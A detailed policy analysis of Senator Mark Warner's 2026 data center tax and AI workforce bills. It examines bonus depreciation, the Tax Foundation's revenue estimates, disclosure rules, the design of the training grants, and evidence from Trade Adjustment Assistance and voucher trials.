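The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) calls bonus depreciation "a valuable tax benefit." Warner argues for the Fund Act on the grounds that if the government supports the infrastructure behind AI, it should also support the workers AI affects. Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors immediate deductions for investment, disagree. They think a neutral tax code should let every business deduct its investment costs at once and then tax the profits. They consider it arbitrary to deny this deduction to AI data centers while allowing it for other companies.

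The two sides disagree about what counts as normal tax treatment. If companies deducted equipment only as fast as it lost value, an investment made with their own money would face an effective tax rate equal to the official 21 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The standard schedule lets them deduct it faster than that, and bonus depreciation faster still, so both are tax breaks by this measure.

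A simple example illustrates the Tax Foundation's position. Suppose the $100 million of servers brings in $108 million after one year and is then worthless. The immediate deduction saves the company $21 million, so it has only $79 million of its own money invested. A year later it pays 21 percent tax on the $108 million and keeps $85.3 million, which is 8 percent more than $79 million. It would have earned the same 8 percent without the tax, so the tax gives it no reason to avoid the investment. If the servers brought in $150 million instead, the government would collect $31.5 million, much more than the $21 million it gave up through the deduction. This is why Lautz and colleagues expect existing taxes to capture a share of any unusually large profits from AI.

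That argument is much weaker when a company borrows the money. The company deducts the cost of the servers immediately and also deducts the interest on the loan that paid for them. Keightley and Gravelle (2025) explain that lenders pay tax on only a limited part of that interest, partly because much of it goes into retirement accounts.

The Congressional Research Service estimates that corporate equipment now has an effective tax rate of 9.3 percent when financed with shareholders' money and −21.2 percent when financed with debt. The first figure is above zero because the estimates include taxes on shareholders and lenders. A negative rate means the tax system subsidizes the investment. With a typical corporate mix of financing, about one-third debt, the rate is 3.3 percent.

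The 2025 law made borrowing even more attractive. Companies can deduct interest up to 30 percent of their earnings, and the law went back to measuring those earnings before depreciation. A large deduction for servers therefore no longer reduces how much interest a company can deduct. The law cut corporations' effective tax rates by about 5 percentage points on investment funded by shareholders and by more than 9 points on investment funded by debt, according to the Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*.

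Warner has a good case for calling the deduction a subsidy when debt pays for most of a data center, but a weaker one when a company uses its own profits. The Fund Act would treat both kinds of company the same way. It might not end the subsidy for borrowers, since the tax rate on debt-financed equipment was −10.7 percent even when the first-year deduction was only 40 percent. Limiting interest deductions on equipment that companies had already written off would address that subsidy more directly.

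The Tax Foundation is right that the Fund Act would single out one industry. Technology companies claimed only 13 percent of all bonus depreciation in 2022, although their share may have grown with the AI boom. Two companies with identical servers would pay different taxes depending on how much AI ran elsewhere in the building. But the current system isn't neutral either. The Congressional Research Service puts the effective tax rate on corporations' commercial and health care buildings at 22.1 percent, compared with 3.3 percent on equipment.

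Lautz and colleagues also warn that the change could push AI investment overseas. U.S. tax law gives companies little reason to move, because equipment used mainly abroad doesn't qualify for bonus depreciation. Companies have to deduct the cost of that equipment in equal yearly amounts, which for computers is slower than the schedule the Fund Act would apply in the United States. Another country could still attract data centers with its own tax breaks.

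The effect on construction in the United States would probably be small. In the $100 million example, the company would need to earn about $3.3 million more before tax to cover the $2.6 million cost, which raises the cost of using the servers by roughly 3 percent. The Congressional Research Service's middle estimate is that a 1 percent rise in such costs reduces business investment by 0.6 percent, which would mean about 2 percent fewer servers in the long run. Some recent research has found a much stronger response, but the agency questions its methods. None of these estimates comes from the AI boom, when companies may care more about getting chips quickly than about a few percent of their cost. Still, the estimates support Warner's claim that the bill would do little to slow AI.

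### How this differs from the tax Warner described in March

In March, Warner cited Henrico County, near Richmond, as an example of what communities could get from data centers. Tax receipts from data centers there helped start an affordable housing project, according to Blockport's *Sen. Mark Warner floats data center tax for worker retraining*. The Fund Act would collect a federal tax and spend it on workers around the country, regardless of where the data centers are.

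As Warner proposed, the bill would tax data centers rather than AI developers or the firms that use AI. Its stated purpose is to raise money from AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly." It would still tax innovation indirectly, since developers need servers to build new models. But the tax would depend on how much equipment a company bought, not on how much it used AI or how many workers it replaced. An existing data center would owe nothing extra until it replaced its equipment, even if its models were doing the work of thousands of office staff, while a new center could owe millions more in its first year, before it had affected anyone's job.

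The Fund Act may also be harder to administer than the "easiest" tax Warner had in mind. It would use the existing corporate income tax, so the IRS would not need a new collection system, but someone would have to work out how much of each data center was used for AI.

Under the Fund Act, a company that stopped buying equipment would soon pay less tax than under current law, because it would still have deductions left to take on equipment it had already bought. Voters who heard Warner promise a "pound of flesh" might also have expected data centers to keep paying more.

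## The Disclosure Act and how much money the tax change would raise

Warner's other July bill, the Disclosure Act, would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers without a green building certificate. It would also require large data centers to report their electricity and water use. The only public estimate of how much Warner's tax change would raise appears to be for this bill. Under that estimate, most of the money would come in the first four years.

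### A tax break for certified buildings

The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* uses the Fund Act's definition of an AI data center but exempts any center certified Gold or Platinum, the top two levels of the Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED) rating system for buildings. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could jointly approve another standard at least as strict. The tax rule has no end date.

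If bonus depreciation is worth about 2.6 percent of the price of equipment, an owner installing $1 billion of servers would gain about $26 million by certifying the building, and would gain again each time it replaced the servers.

Warner's office says the rule would significantly reduce the energy and water that data centers use. That may be optimistic, because the rating doesn't limit a center's size. A 300-megawatt center with a Gold rating would still strain the grid far more than an uncertified 30-megawatt one.

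The exemption is also vague about timing, because it applies to a center that "has obtained" certification but doesn't say by when. Owners claim bonus depreciation for the year they start using the equipment, but a rating based on a building's operations can't come until the building has been running. The bill also recognizes only the most recent version of LEED, so an owner with an older certificate might lose the deduction on its next servers. Warner's office lists the U.S. Green Building Council, which writes LEED, among the bill's supporters. The bill would bring the council customers and let its revisions to LEED change who gets a federal tax break.

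### Reports on energy and water

The reporting rules cover data centers with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not they run AI. A 10-megawatt AI center could therefore lose its deduction without having to report anything, and a 50-megawatt center that stores bank records would have to report but would keep its deduction. Centers that serve only the federal government are exempt, and the White House budget office would write separate rules for those with both government and private customers.

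Each year, operators would report their monthly water and electricity use, along with their peak demand, water sources, long-term power contracts, greenhouse gas emissions and use of backup generators. The Energy Department and the EPA would publish the reports. Operators would have until the end of the following year to file, so some figures would be nearly two years old when the public saw them.

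New centers would have to submit estimates at least 180 days before opening. Warner's office says communities need this information to make good decisions, but a county would normally have approved the site long before that deadline. The estimates could help a utility prepare and help residents judge the next project, but they would come too late for most disputes over whether to build.

Existing centers would have to file their first reports within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The agencies would have the same 180 days to write the filing rules.

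The bill would void any part of a non-disclosure agreement that stopped a company, utility or county from giving the required information to the authorities. It would override state contract law on this point and protect utilities and local governments from being sued for complying. States could share the information with local governments.

Agreements to keep other information secret would remain valid. Operators would have to report any zoning variances or special permits for a center, but not local tax breaks, even though Warner has said that people are angry that they don't know what their local governments gave up. Operators also wouldn't have to report how much of a center they use for AI, which the Treasury would need to know to apply the 20 percent test.

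### Who could impose the fines

An operator that negligently failed to file a report would face a penalty of up to $50,000 a day, and one that knowingly failed to file or knowingly submitted a false or misleading report would face up to $100,000 a day. King & Spalding's guide for companies, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), suggests that both penalties apply to misleading reports. But under the bill's wording, the lower penalty applies only to missing reports, so an operator that made an honest but poor estimate of its first year's water use would owe no penalty.

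The bill makes violators "subject to a civil penalty" without saying who would assess or collect it. Warner's summary says the Energy Department and the EPA could fine operators, but the bill doesn't name a federal enforcer, as the law firm King & Spalding points out.

The bill does give states that volunteer to receive the reports the power to impose fines. In other states, operators would report directly to the two agencies, although according to Warner's summary all operators would report to their states. The agencies might try to claim the same power through regulations, or the Justice Department might sue to collect the fines, but a company could challenge either move. A state that wanted to attract data centers could decline to take part, and its operators might then face little risk of being fined. Warner could fix this by naming the agencies in the penalty clause.

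### How the two bills conflict

The Fund Act has no exemption for certified buildings. If Congress passed both bills, the owner of a Gold-rated AI data center would keep bonus depreciation under the Disclosure Act and lose it under the Fund Act. Each bill would also add a paragraph with the same number to the same section of the tax code.

A court might reconcile the bills by denying everyone the deduction for five years and then restoring it for certified data centers. Warner may have meant the bills as alternatives, but his office presents them as one package.

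Passing both acts could also leave the Fund with very little money. The Treasury would transfer to it only the revenue from the Fund Act's own tax changes, according to the U.S. Senate text. If the Disclosure Act had already taken the deduction away from uncertified centers, the Fund Act would raise more revenue only from certified ones. The Disclosure Act doesn't dedicate its revenue to any purpose, so the money it raised would go into the general budget.

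The bills' purposes also conflict. The Disclosure Act would work best if every owner earned a certificate, but then its tax change would raise no money. The Fund Act depends on owners losing the deduction and would give them no reason to get certified.

### The Tax Foundation's estimate

In August 2026, Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation estimated that the Disclosure Act would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. This conventional estimate leaves out any effect on the size of the economy. Their dynamic estimate, which includes that effect, is $18.2 billion.

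| Year | Conventional estimate (billions) | Dynamic estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $6.9 | $6.9 |
| 2028 | $6.4 | $6.4 |
| 2029 | $6.3 | $5.6 |
| 2030 | $6.4 | $5.4 |
| 2031 | $3.7 | $2.5 |
| 2032 | $1.9 | $0.5 |
| 2033 | $0.6 | −$1.1 |
| 2034 | −$0.3 | −$2.1 |
| 2035 | −$0.8 | −$2.7 |
| 2036 | −$1.1 | −$3.1 |
| Total | $29.9 | $18.2 |

The Tax Foundation opposes the bill, consistent with its support for immediate deductions. That view probably matters more for the dynamic estimate, which depends on how much companies cut investment when their costs rise. The group expects the economy to be less than 0.05 percent smaller in the long run. Even that small loss changes the estimate a lot because the tax change raises so little. In an economy of more than $30 trillion, 0.05 percent is over $15 billion a year, and the federal government would have collected part of that in taxes.

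The conventional estimate depends mainly on how much equipment would lose the deduction. In the central case, half of data centers pass the 20 percent AI threshold and a tenth of those are certified, which leaves $65 billion of equipment without bonus depreciation in 2027. In the low case, 35 percent pass the threshold and a quarter of those are certified, and the bill raises $17.5 billion over the decade. In the high case, 70 percent pass, none are certified, and the bill raises $46.6 billion.

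These percentages imply that all three cases start from about $144 billion of data center investment in 2027, which looks low. Lautz and colleagues themselves cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that a few of the largest AI companies will spend $581 billion on capital investment in 2026. Some of that pays for buildings, land and sites abroad, but the gap is still large. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation, technology companies claimed $152.3 billion of bonus depreciation in 2022, before most of the AI boom, although that figure includes telecommunications companies and chipmakers. Revenue rises almost in proportion to the amount of equipment affected, so the bill could raise more than the Tax Foundation's high case.

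The tax change could also raise less if more owners get certified. Owners have $26 million at stake for every $1 billion of servers and can design new centers to qualify, so 10 percent seems a low guess for the share of new centers that would be certified. If half of AI data centers were certified and nothing else in the central case changed, revenue over the decade would fall to about $17 billion.

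Neither bill seems to have an official revenue estimate. The Joint Committee on Taxation produces those for Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026). On August 31, Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, urged senators to ask the committee how much ending bonus depreciation for data centers could raise.

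### Why the money fades

Suppose a profitable company buys $100 million of servers every year. In the first year without bonus depreciation, it pays $16.8 million more tax. In the second year, the new servers again add $16.8 million to its tax, but the company also deducts $32 million for the previous year's servers, which saves it $6.7 million. Its tax that year is only $10.1 million higher than with bonus depreciation.

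By the sixth year, the company's deductions for old and new servers add up to $100 million, the same amount it would have deducted with bonus depreciation, so from then on it pays no extra tax. The Treasury keeps the $37.8 million it has gained as long as the company keeps buying at the same rate, but it gains nothing more.

If the rule ends after five years, the Treasury loses the money it gained. In the sixth year, the company can deduct the full cost of its new servers at once while still deducting the cost of the old ones.

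| Year | Extra tax if the rule is permanent (millions) | Extra tax if the rule ends after five years (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16.8 | $16.8 |
| 2 | $10.1 | $10.1 |
| 3 | $6.0 | $6.0 |
| 4 | $3.6 | $3.6 |
| 5 | $1.2 | $1.2 |
| 6 | 0 | −$16.8 |
| 7 | 0 | −$10.1 |
| 8 | 0 | −$6.0 |
| 9 | 0 | −$3.6 |
| 10 | 0 | −$1.2 |
| Total, before rounding | $37.8 | 0 |

Growth in purchases slows the decline. If the company bought 10 percent more servers each year, a permanent rule would still bring in about $5.1 million extra in the sixth year, and that amount would grow with its purchases.

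The Tax Foundation's estimate assumes that the amount of equipment affected grows 20.5 percent a year through 2030, which keeps revenue above $6 billion, and then gradually declines. Revenue turns negative in 2034 in this estimate because owners are buying less equipment while still deducting what they bought during the boom. If investment kept growing, revenue could stay positive for longer.

### What the Fund might receive

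The conventional estimate totals $29.7 billion over its first five years, or about $5.9 billion a year. This is probably the best available guide to what the Fund would get, but it is rough because neither the Joint Committee nor the Tax Foundation appears to have estimated the Fund Act itself. Removing the exemption for certified buildings would raise the central figure to about $33 billion.

The Fund might not receive all of this revenue. Each transfer would cover the previous 12 months, so the first might not arrive until a year after the bill became law. The Treasury's power to make transfers would end on the law's fifth anniversary, so it would have to calculate and transfer the fifth year's revenue by that day. If it missed the deadline, the Fund would lose about $3.7 billion, based on the Tax Foundation's figures. Even if the money arrived in time, the bill's worker programs would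 expire on that anniversary.

Later revenue losses would come out of the general budget. The Tax Foundation's conventional estimate includes only $2.2 billion of these losses by 2036 because it assumes the rule is permanent. If the Fund Act's ban ended after five years, as Warner's office says it would, the losses would eventually be about as large as the Fund's income, provided owners had enough profit to use their remaining deductions.

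The Fund Act would therefore work much like an interest-free loan from data center owners to the government. In the table, the Treasury loses each amount five years after collecting it. If the government would otherwise borrow at 4 percent, having $37.8 million five years early is worth about $6.7 million. That is 18 cents for every dollar put into the Fund, and the general budget would eventually pay the other 82 cents. This weakens Warner's case that the companies building AI would pay to help the workers affected by AI.

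### Would data centers move abroad?

Lautz and colleagues warn that if data centers moved abroad, other AI investment could follow. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports a similar warning from Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but his was about what would happen if the United States blocked data centers. He wants to end their subsidies and predicts that demand will get them built anyway.

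Recent history gives his prediction some support. Construction of U.S. data centers quadrupled in four years, according to a Senate white paper cited by Roundtable Weekly, a newsletter from a real estate lobbying group. For about half that time, the first-year deduction was shrinking, from 100 percent in 2022 to 40 percent at the start of 2025. Companies might have built even more with the full deduction, but its decline didn't stop the boom.

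A foreign site would also have to save a company more than the 2.6 percent that losing bonus depreciation would cost, and U.S. tax law already requires slower deductions for equipment used abroad. Companies would have more reason to plan around a permanent rule than a five-year one, but the Tax Foundation forecasts that the economy would be less than 0.05 percent smaller, which is hard to reconcile with a large move abroad.

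The group's complaint about complexity is more convincing. The Treasury would have to measure AI use and check certificates, and under the Disclosure Act it would have to keep doing both indefinitely, even after the rule stopped raising money.

### Do existing taxes already reach AI profits?

Lautz and colleagues expect existing taxes to capture some of AI's gains through wages and capital gains as well as corporate profits. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid AI growth could bring in as much as $216 billion in additional federal revenue by 2030, far more than the $6.4 billion the Tax Foundation expects the Disclosure Act to raise that year.

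The increase would be smaller if more of the gains went to investors than to workers, because the United States taxes income from capital more lightly than wages. That could well happen if AI replaced many workers, so existing taxes might raise too little money just when workers most needed Warner's programs.

Bonus depreciation also delays the tax on AI companies' profits. In *Microsoft’s US Taxes Drop, Revenue Jumps After Trump Cuts*, Gardner (2026) noted that Microsoft and other technology companies were spending heavily on AI. Gardner, who works for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning think tank, added that data center spending clearly qualifies for depreciation. A company that keeps increasing its purchases can put off part of its tax for years, and Warner's rule would shorten that delay.

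However, it would not raise the tax rate on those profits. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers are choosing among AI taxes before deciding what a tax should achieve. Leddy reports that Gordon, Patel and ITEP prefer stronger taxes on income from capital in general. Such taxes could keep raising money after data center construction slowed, and they would also reach investors who profit from AI without owning servers.

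Warner could reply that he wants to pay for worker programs, not fix the whole budget, and that higher tax receipts from AI would not automatically go to people who lose their jobs. His tax change might also help by raising money early, since layoffs could come before the profits do. But Congress could dedicate money to workers without changing depreciation. If it needed the money early, it could borrow it and pay the interest, and it would not have to decide how much of each building runs AI.

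## What the Fund would pay for

Section 2 of the Fund Act would add a temporary program to the main federal job training law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. The Labor Department would run the program, mostly by giving money to states, local workforce boards, colleges and employers. A laid-off bookkeeper would go to her existing local job center rather than to the Fund, and the center might use the Fund's money to pay for her course.

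### Who would control the money

The Treasury would transfer the revenue to the Fund automatically each year, but the Labor Department could not spend it without Congress's approval. The U.S. Senate text makes the money available only "to the extent provided for by appropriation Acts," which are separate laws that Congress normally passes every year. Until Congress approved the spending, the money would be held in government bonds. The bill requires the Fund's money to add to existing spending instead of replacing it, but a later law could override that requirement, so Congress could approve the spending and cut the regular training budget by the same amount.

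The Labor Secretary would decide how to divide the money. The bill sets only one amount, $3 million for a study of job data, so one secretary could spend most of the Fund on training and another on grants to employers.

A National Workforce Transition Board would advise the Labor Secretary. It would include the secretaries of labor, education and commerce, and its other members would be one-third from business, one-third from labor, and one-third from government and education. Under the bill, the board would publish an annual strategy and recommend how much to spend on each activity, although Warner's office describes it as administering the Fund. The Labor Secretary would have to consult the board on some programs but could ignore its advice. The Labor Secretary would also choose the other members, whose five-year terms would last about as long as the program.

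| Use | Route from the Labor Department | Priority for workers facing job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Individual training accounts | Local areas, then training providers | Yes |
| Tuition grants | States, then colleges and training providers | No |
| Industry partnerships | States, then local boards, then partnerships | Yes |
| Employer grants | States or local boards, then employers | Yes |
| Support such as child care | Provided by the department | Yes |
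| Pilot programs | Organizations that win grants | Yes |
| Better job data | Federal agencies and states | Not applicable |

### Training accounts

CLASP (2022), an anti-poverty policy group, describes an individual training account as a voucher for a course. Under the U.S. Code, a job center first decides whether someone needs training to find work that would support them or pay as much as their last job. The person then chooses a course from an approved list, and the center pays the provider. The course must lead to work in the area or somewhere the person is willing to commute or move to.

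In a July speech, Warner called these "portable training accounts" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). But the bill would use the existing vouchers, so workers would not have a balance to take from job to job.

The Fund Act would drop two current rules. One limits accounts to people who can't get enough help from other grants, such as federal Pell Grants for low-income college students. Without it, centers could approve people faster, but the Fund might pay for some courses that a Pell Grant would have covered. The other rule applies to part of the current funding and gives priority to people who receive public assistance, have low incomes or lack basic skills. Dropping it would help laid-off office workers, many of whom earned too much to qualify for priority, but poorer job seekers would have to compete with them for the Fund's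 money.

### Tuition grants

States could use a second type of grant to help people earn degrees or other credentials in fields that need workers. The student would pay a third of the cost when she enrolled, and the grant could cover the rest. If she dropped out, she would owe another third. For a $9,000 course, she would pay $3,000 at the start and another $3,000 if she dropped out.

The penalty would discourage people from enrolling in courses they don't intend to finish. But the bill makes no exceptions, so a student would owe the extra $3,000 even if she left because her child was ill or because she had found a good job, which is what the program is supposed to help people do.

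Virginia already has a similar rule for short job training courses that don't count toward a degree. Students pay a third on enrolling and agree to pay another third if they don't finish, according to the Code of Virginia's *Student grants*. In the year to June 2025, students completed the training in 94 percent of the 18,858 enrollments and earned a credential in about 70 percent, according to the State Council of Higher Education for Virginia's *New Economy Workforce Credential Grant Annual Report 2025* (2026). Colleges recorded credentials for 75 percent of enrollments in construction but only 29 percent in computing and mathematics, which may suit displaced office workers better. Some students may have earned credentials that their colleges didn't record.

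Virginia's students paid an average of $997, and the state caps the first payment at $2,000. The Fund Act doesn't cap that payment, and its grants could also pay for associate and bachelor's degrees. If a degree cost $45,000, the bill, read literally, would require the student to pay $15,000 on enrolling. Few people who had just lost a job could afford that, and the bill doesn't mention paying in installments.

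Virginia also encourages colleges to help students finish by paying the college a third of the cost when a student completes the training and another third when the student earns the credential. The Fund Act has no such rule, although state agencies could write their own regulations for the grants. The Act also doesn't specify whether a dropout's second payment would replace grant money or go to the college in addition to it.

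The tuition grants would not have to give priority to workers facing job loss. Colleges and training providers would choose the participants, who could be students or people who already have jobs. A displaced worker could presumably qualify by enrolling as a student, but so could an 18-year-old who had never worked. This part of the bill is closest to Warner's April idea of paying freshmen to switch from business to nursing.

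### Industry partnerships and employer grants

The bill would also pay for sectoral training, which prepares people for jobs in a particular industry and which employers usually help design. Local boards would choose partnerships of at least three organizations, such as employers, unions, community colleges and apprenticeship sponsors. None of the three would have to be an employer, so a state board, a local board and a college could qualify. Boards would give priority to partnerships that met at least one of several conditions. One is a commitment from employers to interview, hire or promote people who finish, but a partnership could get priority without it by meeting another condition.

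Partnerships could also train people for low-wage industries, but only if the funding depended on measurable improvements in pay, benefits or other aspects of the jobs. Some could test a basic credential in AI skills that employers in different industries would recognize.

Employers could get grants to retrain workers whose jobs they expected AI to change, or to move them into other jobs. Each employer would have to explain how AI was changing the work and sign a compact with the Labor Secretary. The compact would set targets for keeping or moving workers, pay standards for those who changed jobs, and procedures for consulting workers and reporting results. It would also have to let the government recover the money if the employer broke the rules.

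The employer would choose which workers the grant covered. It could retrain 50 people in one department and lay off 500 in another, unless the compact prohibited that. The bill allows employers to set targets for "responsible transitioning," a term it doesn't define, so a firm might be able to count layoffs toward its target if it helped the workers find new jobs. It's also unclear whether a firm would have to repay the grant just for missing a target.

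A grant could also pay for training that the firm would have provided anyway. The bill requires the money to add to employers' own spending, but officials would have to guess what a firm would have spent without it. Technology companies could also apply, so a company that lost bonus depreciation on its data centers might get some of the money back to retrain its own staff.

### Living costs, job data and pilots

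Free training is little help to someone who can't afford to stop working or pay for child care. The Labor Department would have to develop support for people in the Fund's programs. That support could include child care, transportation, housing and health benefits. Local areas can already pay for child care and transportation with existing federal money, according to CLASP, but current law limits this to people who can't get the help from another program.

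The bill doesn't guarantee participants an income while they train. People who had lost a job could collect unemployment benefits until those ran out, but graduates who had never worked generally wouldn't qualify. Employer grants could include wage support, but only for the employer's own workers.

Pilot programs could test additional unemployment benefits, apprenticeships, and benefits that stay with workers when they change jobs. They could also test wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If the insurance covered half the difference, a worker who went from a $70,000 job to a $50,000 job would receive $10,000 a year for as long as the program allowed. The bill would allow pilots only on a limited scale, so most displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs would not get wage insurance.

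The money for job data could help researchers learn how AI is affecting employment. States could get grants to add job titles, hours and locations to the wage records they collect from employers. If researchers could link those records to workers' ages, they would have figures that national surveys lack on young workers in each occupation.

The Labor Department would have to set aside money for better data systems on the day it submitted an interim report, which would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. But the first transfer of tax revenue to the Fund might not arrive until about six months later. Congress could cover the gap by putting other money into the Fund.

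### Why nobody would have to prove that AI took their job

Workers would get priority if they had lost a job or faced some other disruption, needed help moving into stable work, and belonged to at least one of six groups. The groups include displaced workers, people receiving unemployment benefits, recent graduates, people whose pay or hours had fallen substantially, and anyone trying to move into an industry that needs workers. These groups would exclude few people who needed help finding work.

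Workers would not have to show that AI was the "sole or primary cause" of the problem. The Labor Secretary would use evidence such as unemployment claims, wage records and hiring trends to decide which groups to help first. The bill's wording would not stop a job center from asking for proof that AI had played a smaller part, but its instructions to the secretary suggest that Warner doesn't want individual investigations.

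The rule would get help to workers faster. If officials had to determine the cause of each job loss, people could wait months for training. Employers might also deny AI's role to avoid bad publicity, or falsely blame AI to help their former workers.

The disadvantage is that much of the money could go to people AI had not affected. A worker whose furniture factory closed because of foreign competition could qualify on the same terms as a programmer replaced by AI. The factory worker needs help too, but Warner justifies the tax change by saying that AI companies should help pay for the disruption they cause. Spending on other workers would also leave less for those affected by AI. If the Fund received about $5.9 billion a year and spent all of it on 1 million people, each would get about $5,900 worth of help.

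A narrower bill from Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would create training grants for workers displaced by automation and authorize another $40 million a year for existing grants to displaced workers, according to congress.wiki's *Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2026* (2026). That would tie the money more closely to its purpose, but someone would still have to decide which workers automation had displaced.

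Warner's rule seems better for individual workers, because even economists find it hard to identify the cause of a job loss. The Labor Secretary could still focus the money on people affected by AI if she favored occupations where AI can do much of the work and hiring has fallen. That would sometimes help people who lost their jobs for other reasons, but it would not require thousands of separate investigations.

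### Where the money would go

In March, Warner wanted a tax on data centers to benefit the communities near them. In his July speech, he again said that the places hosting AI infrastructure should share in its benefits. But the Fund Act reserves no money for those places.

Each local area would get the same share of the training-account money as it now gets of existing federal workforce funding. The formula on GovInfo divides most of the existing funding for adults generally among states using three equally weighted factors: the number of unemployed people living in areas with high unemployment, how far unemployment exceeds a set level, and the number of low-income adults. States can use the same method to divide the money among their local areas, according to FindLaw.

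The set level is 4.5 percent of the labor force, according to FindLaw. An area with 100,000 people in its labor force and 6 percent unemployment would have 1,500 "excess" unemployed. At 4 percent, it would have none, unless part of the area had high unemployment. A prosperous county with many data centers would therefore probably get a small share, even if much of the tax revenue came from there.

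The formula doesn't measure AI's effects either. If a city's banks stopped hiring graduates and they settled for restaurant work, the city's share might not change, because they wouldn't count as unemployed. The formula also leaves college students out of its count of low-income adults where practicable, even though Warner is especially worried about their prospects after graduation. It works better for mass layoffs, since an area's share would usually grow if its unemployment rose faster than elsewhere, but only after the rise appeared in official figures.

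Data centers may be far from the places losing jobs. An AI model running in Loudoun County can do work for an insurance office in Connecticut or a bank in North Carolina. Belmore reported that Warner expects corporate and finance jobs to disappear while electricians and plumbers gain work building and powering data centers. A rural county with a new data center could gain construction jobs while a city full of offices loses jobs. Both could happen in Northern Virginia, which has many office workers as well as data centers.

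To help displaced workers, the Fund should send money to the places losing jobs, so Warner has good reason not to distribute it by the location of data centers. But this leaves him little to offer people who object to a data center near their homes. The Labor Secretary could send some of the partnership and employer grants, which don't follow the formula, to host communities. However, those grants would still have to give priority to workers facing disruption, and living near a data center doesn't count as disruption.

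The AI Now Institute's *Economic Development* argues that more than a decade of data center construction has not brought host communities the economic gains supporters expected. The institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants local governments to tax the electricity that data centers use. A local tax could pay for nearby schools or housing, which would be closer to what Warner described in March.

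### Supporters and critics

Sen. Mark Warner's office lists two supporters of the Fund Act, both from think tanks. Veronica Goodman of the liberal Center for American Progress said the bill would help prepare workers for possible disruption. Shalin Jyotishi of New America praised its industry partnerships, better data and time limit. He also said it would cost ordinary Americans nothing. That's true at first, but the general budget would eventually cover most of the cost as data center owners took their delayed deductions.

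The list includes no union or employer, although the plan depends on both. Unions were quicker to support a rival bill from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, which would also use money from the AI industry to help workers. The presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed it in September, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). They praised Kelly for giving workers a say in how AI is used. Warner's bill would give labor a third of the appointed seats on its board, which could only advise.

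One of the strongest criticisms of the bill is that its training accounts resemble the "traditional government training program" that Warner himself predicted in April would fail. The money for them would go through the existing job centers, using the existing vouchers and list of approved providers. The partnerships, employer compacts and wage insurance are less traditional, but the bill doesn't guarantee any of them a particular share of the money.

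## What earlier retraining programs achieved

Some evidence supports Warner's prediction that a traditional training program would fail. The federal government has offered job seekers training vouchers since 1998, and the best test of them found no increase in earnings within 30 months. Training that employers help design has done much better in trials, and personal help with finding a job also seems to work. Wage insurance looks promising, at least for older workers.

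### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The closest precedent for the Fund is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost their jobs because of imports or because their employer moved production abroad. Workers, their union or their employer filed a petition for everyone affected by a layoff. A Labor Department investigator then decided whether trade had caused the layoff. If it had, the workers could get free training and extra unemployment payments while they studied. Before 2009, those payments could last up to 104 weeks for full-time students, plus 26 weeks for people who needed remedial classes, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*. Congress let the program's authorization lapse in 2022, so the department stopped approving new groups of workers.

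The two best-known studies of the program reached opposite conclusions. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. Participants earned less at first, as people in full-time classes would, but they were still earning less in the fourth year. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urged Congress to let the program expire, noting that three earlier evaluations had also found it ineffective.

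*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used 20 years of earnings records to study workers who petitioned for Trade Adjustment Assistance. Some investigators approved petitions more readily than others, and cases were assigned to them almost at random, so similar workers could get different decisions. Ten years later, workers whose petitions succeeded because of this had earned about $50,000 more in total than those whose petitions failed, but by then they no longer earned more per year.

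Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of comparison groups. A person whose factory closed because of Chinese imports may find it harder to get work than someone of the same age and pay who lost a job for another reason, because the whole local industry may be shrinking. If so, Schochet and colleagues' method would make the program look worse than it was. Hyman mostly avoided this problem by comparing people who had all applied for the same program. He also followed them for much longer, which matters because people who spend two years in training need time to make up the lost pay.

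Hyman's result applies only to borderline cases, because every investigator would have approved the most obvious ones. But his study is the more convincing of the two, and it suggests that long training that comes with an income can benefit displaced workers.

His method also supports Warner's decision not to make people prove that AI took their jobs. It works only because trained investigators disagreed about whether imports had caused a layoff, even though customs records show what a country imports. The Labor Department would have much less evidence for deciding whether AI had caused one.

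### A randomized test of training vouchers

The government tested the vouchers behind the Fund's individual training accounts in a randomized trial under the Workforce Investment Act, the predecessor of today's job training law. Between November 2011 and April 2013, researchers assigned more than 34,000 job seekers at more than 200 job centers to three groups, according to Mathematica, the research firm that led the study.

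One group could use everything the centers offered, including vouchers. A second group could get personal help from staff, but for 15 months it could not get vouchers or other training money from the federal programs for adults and displaced workers. The third could use only basic services, such as job listings and computers. People in all three groups could still pay for courses themselves or with other grants, including Pell Grants. Because the researchers picked the 28 local areas at random, the results should apply to most of the country.

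Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports that access to training vouchers did not raise employment or earnings within 30 months. People lost pay while they were in class and did not make it up afterward. The report estimates a net cost to society of about $5,000 per person with access to training, or about half that using payroll records instead of a survey.

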